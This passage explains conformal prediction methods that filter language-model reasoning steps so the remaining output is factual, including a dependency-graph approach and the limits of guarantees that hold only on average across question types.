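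Removing claims one at a time is also unsuitable for reasoning, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solution writes the slope of a line in two ways and then sets them equal. The earlier method removed the second expression but kept the step that used it, so the argument no longer made sense even though each remaining claim was true.

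They therefore require every remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and the method considers only sets of steps that include every step they depend on. It then chooses a threshold in the same way as before. On mathematics problems, 90% of the shortened solutions met this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. The method missed its target when the researchers chose the threshold without using the graph. The guarantee also depends on the graph being adequate, which they could check only by experiment.

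In both methods, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new questions, so under a 90% guarantee some responses can have less than a 90% chance of being free of errors. If half the questions are algebra and half are geometry, the method can meet its target with 98% of algebra responses free of errors and only 82% of geometry responses. A student who asks only about geometry would then find errors in 18% of responses, nearly twice the 10% target. The threshold reflects only the mix of questions in the calibration set, so a developer who wants the guarantee to hold for geometry needs labelled geometry questions. Later methods extend the guarantee to chosen groups, much as multicalibration does for confidence.
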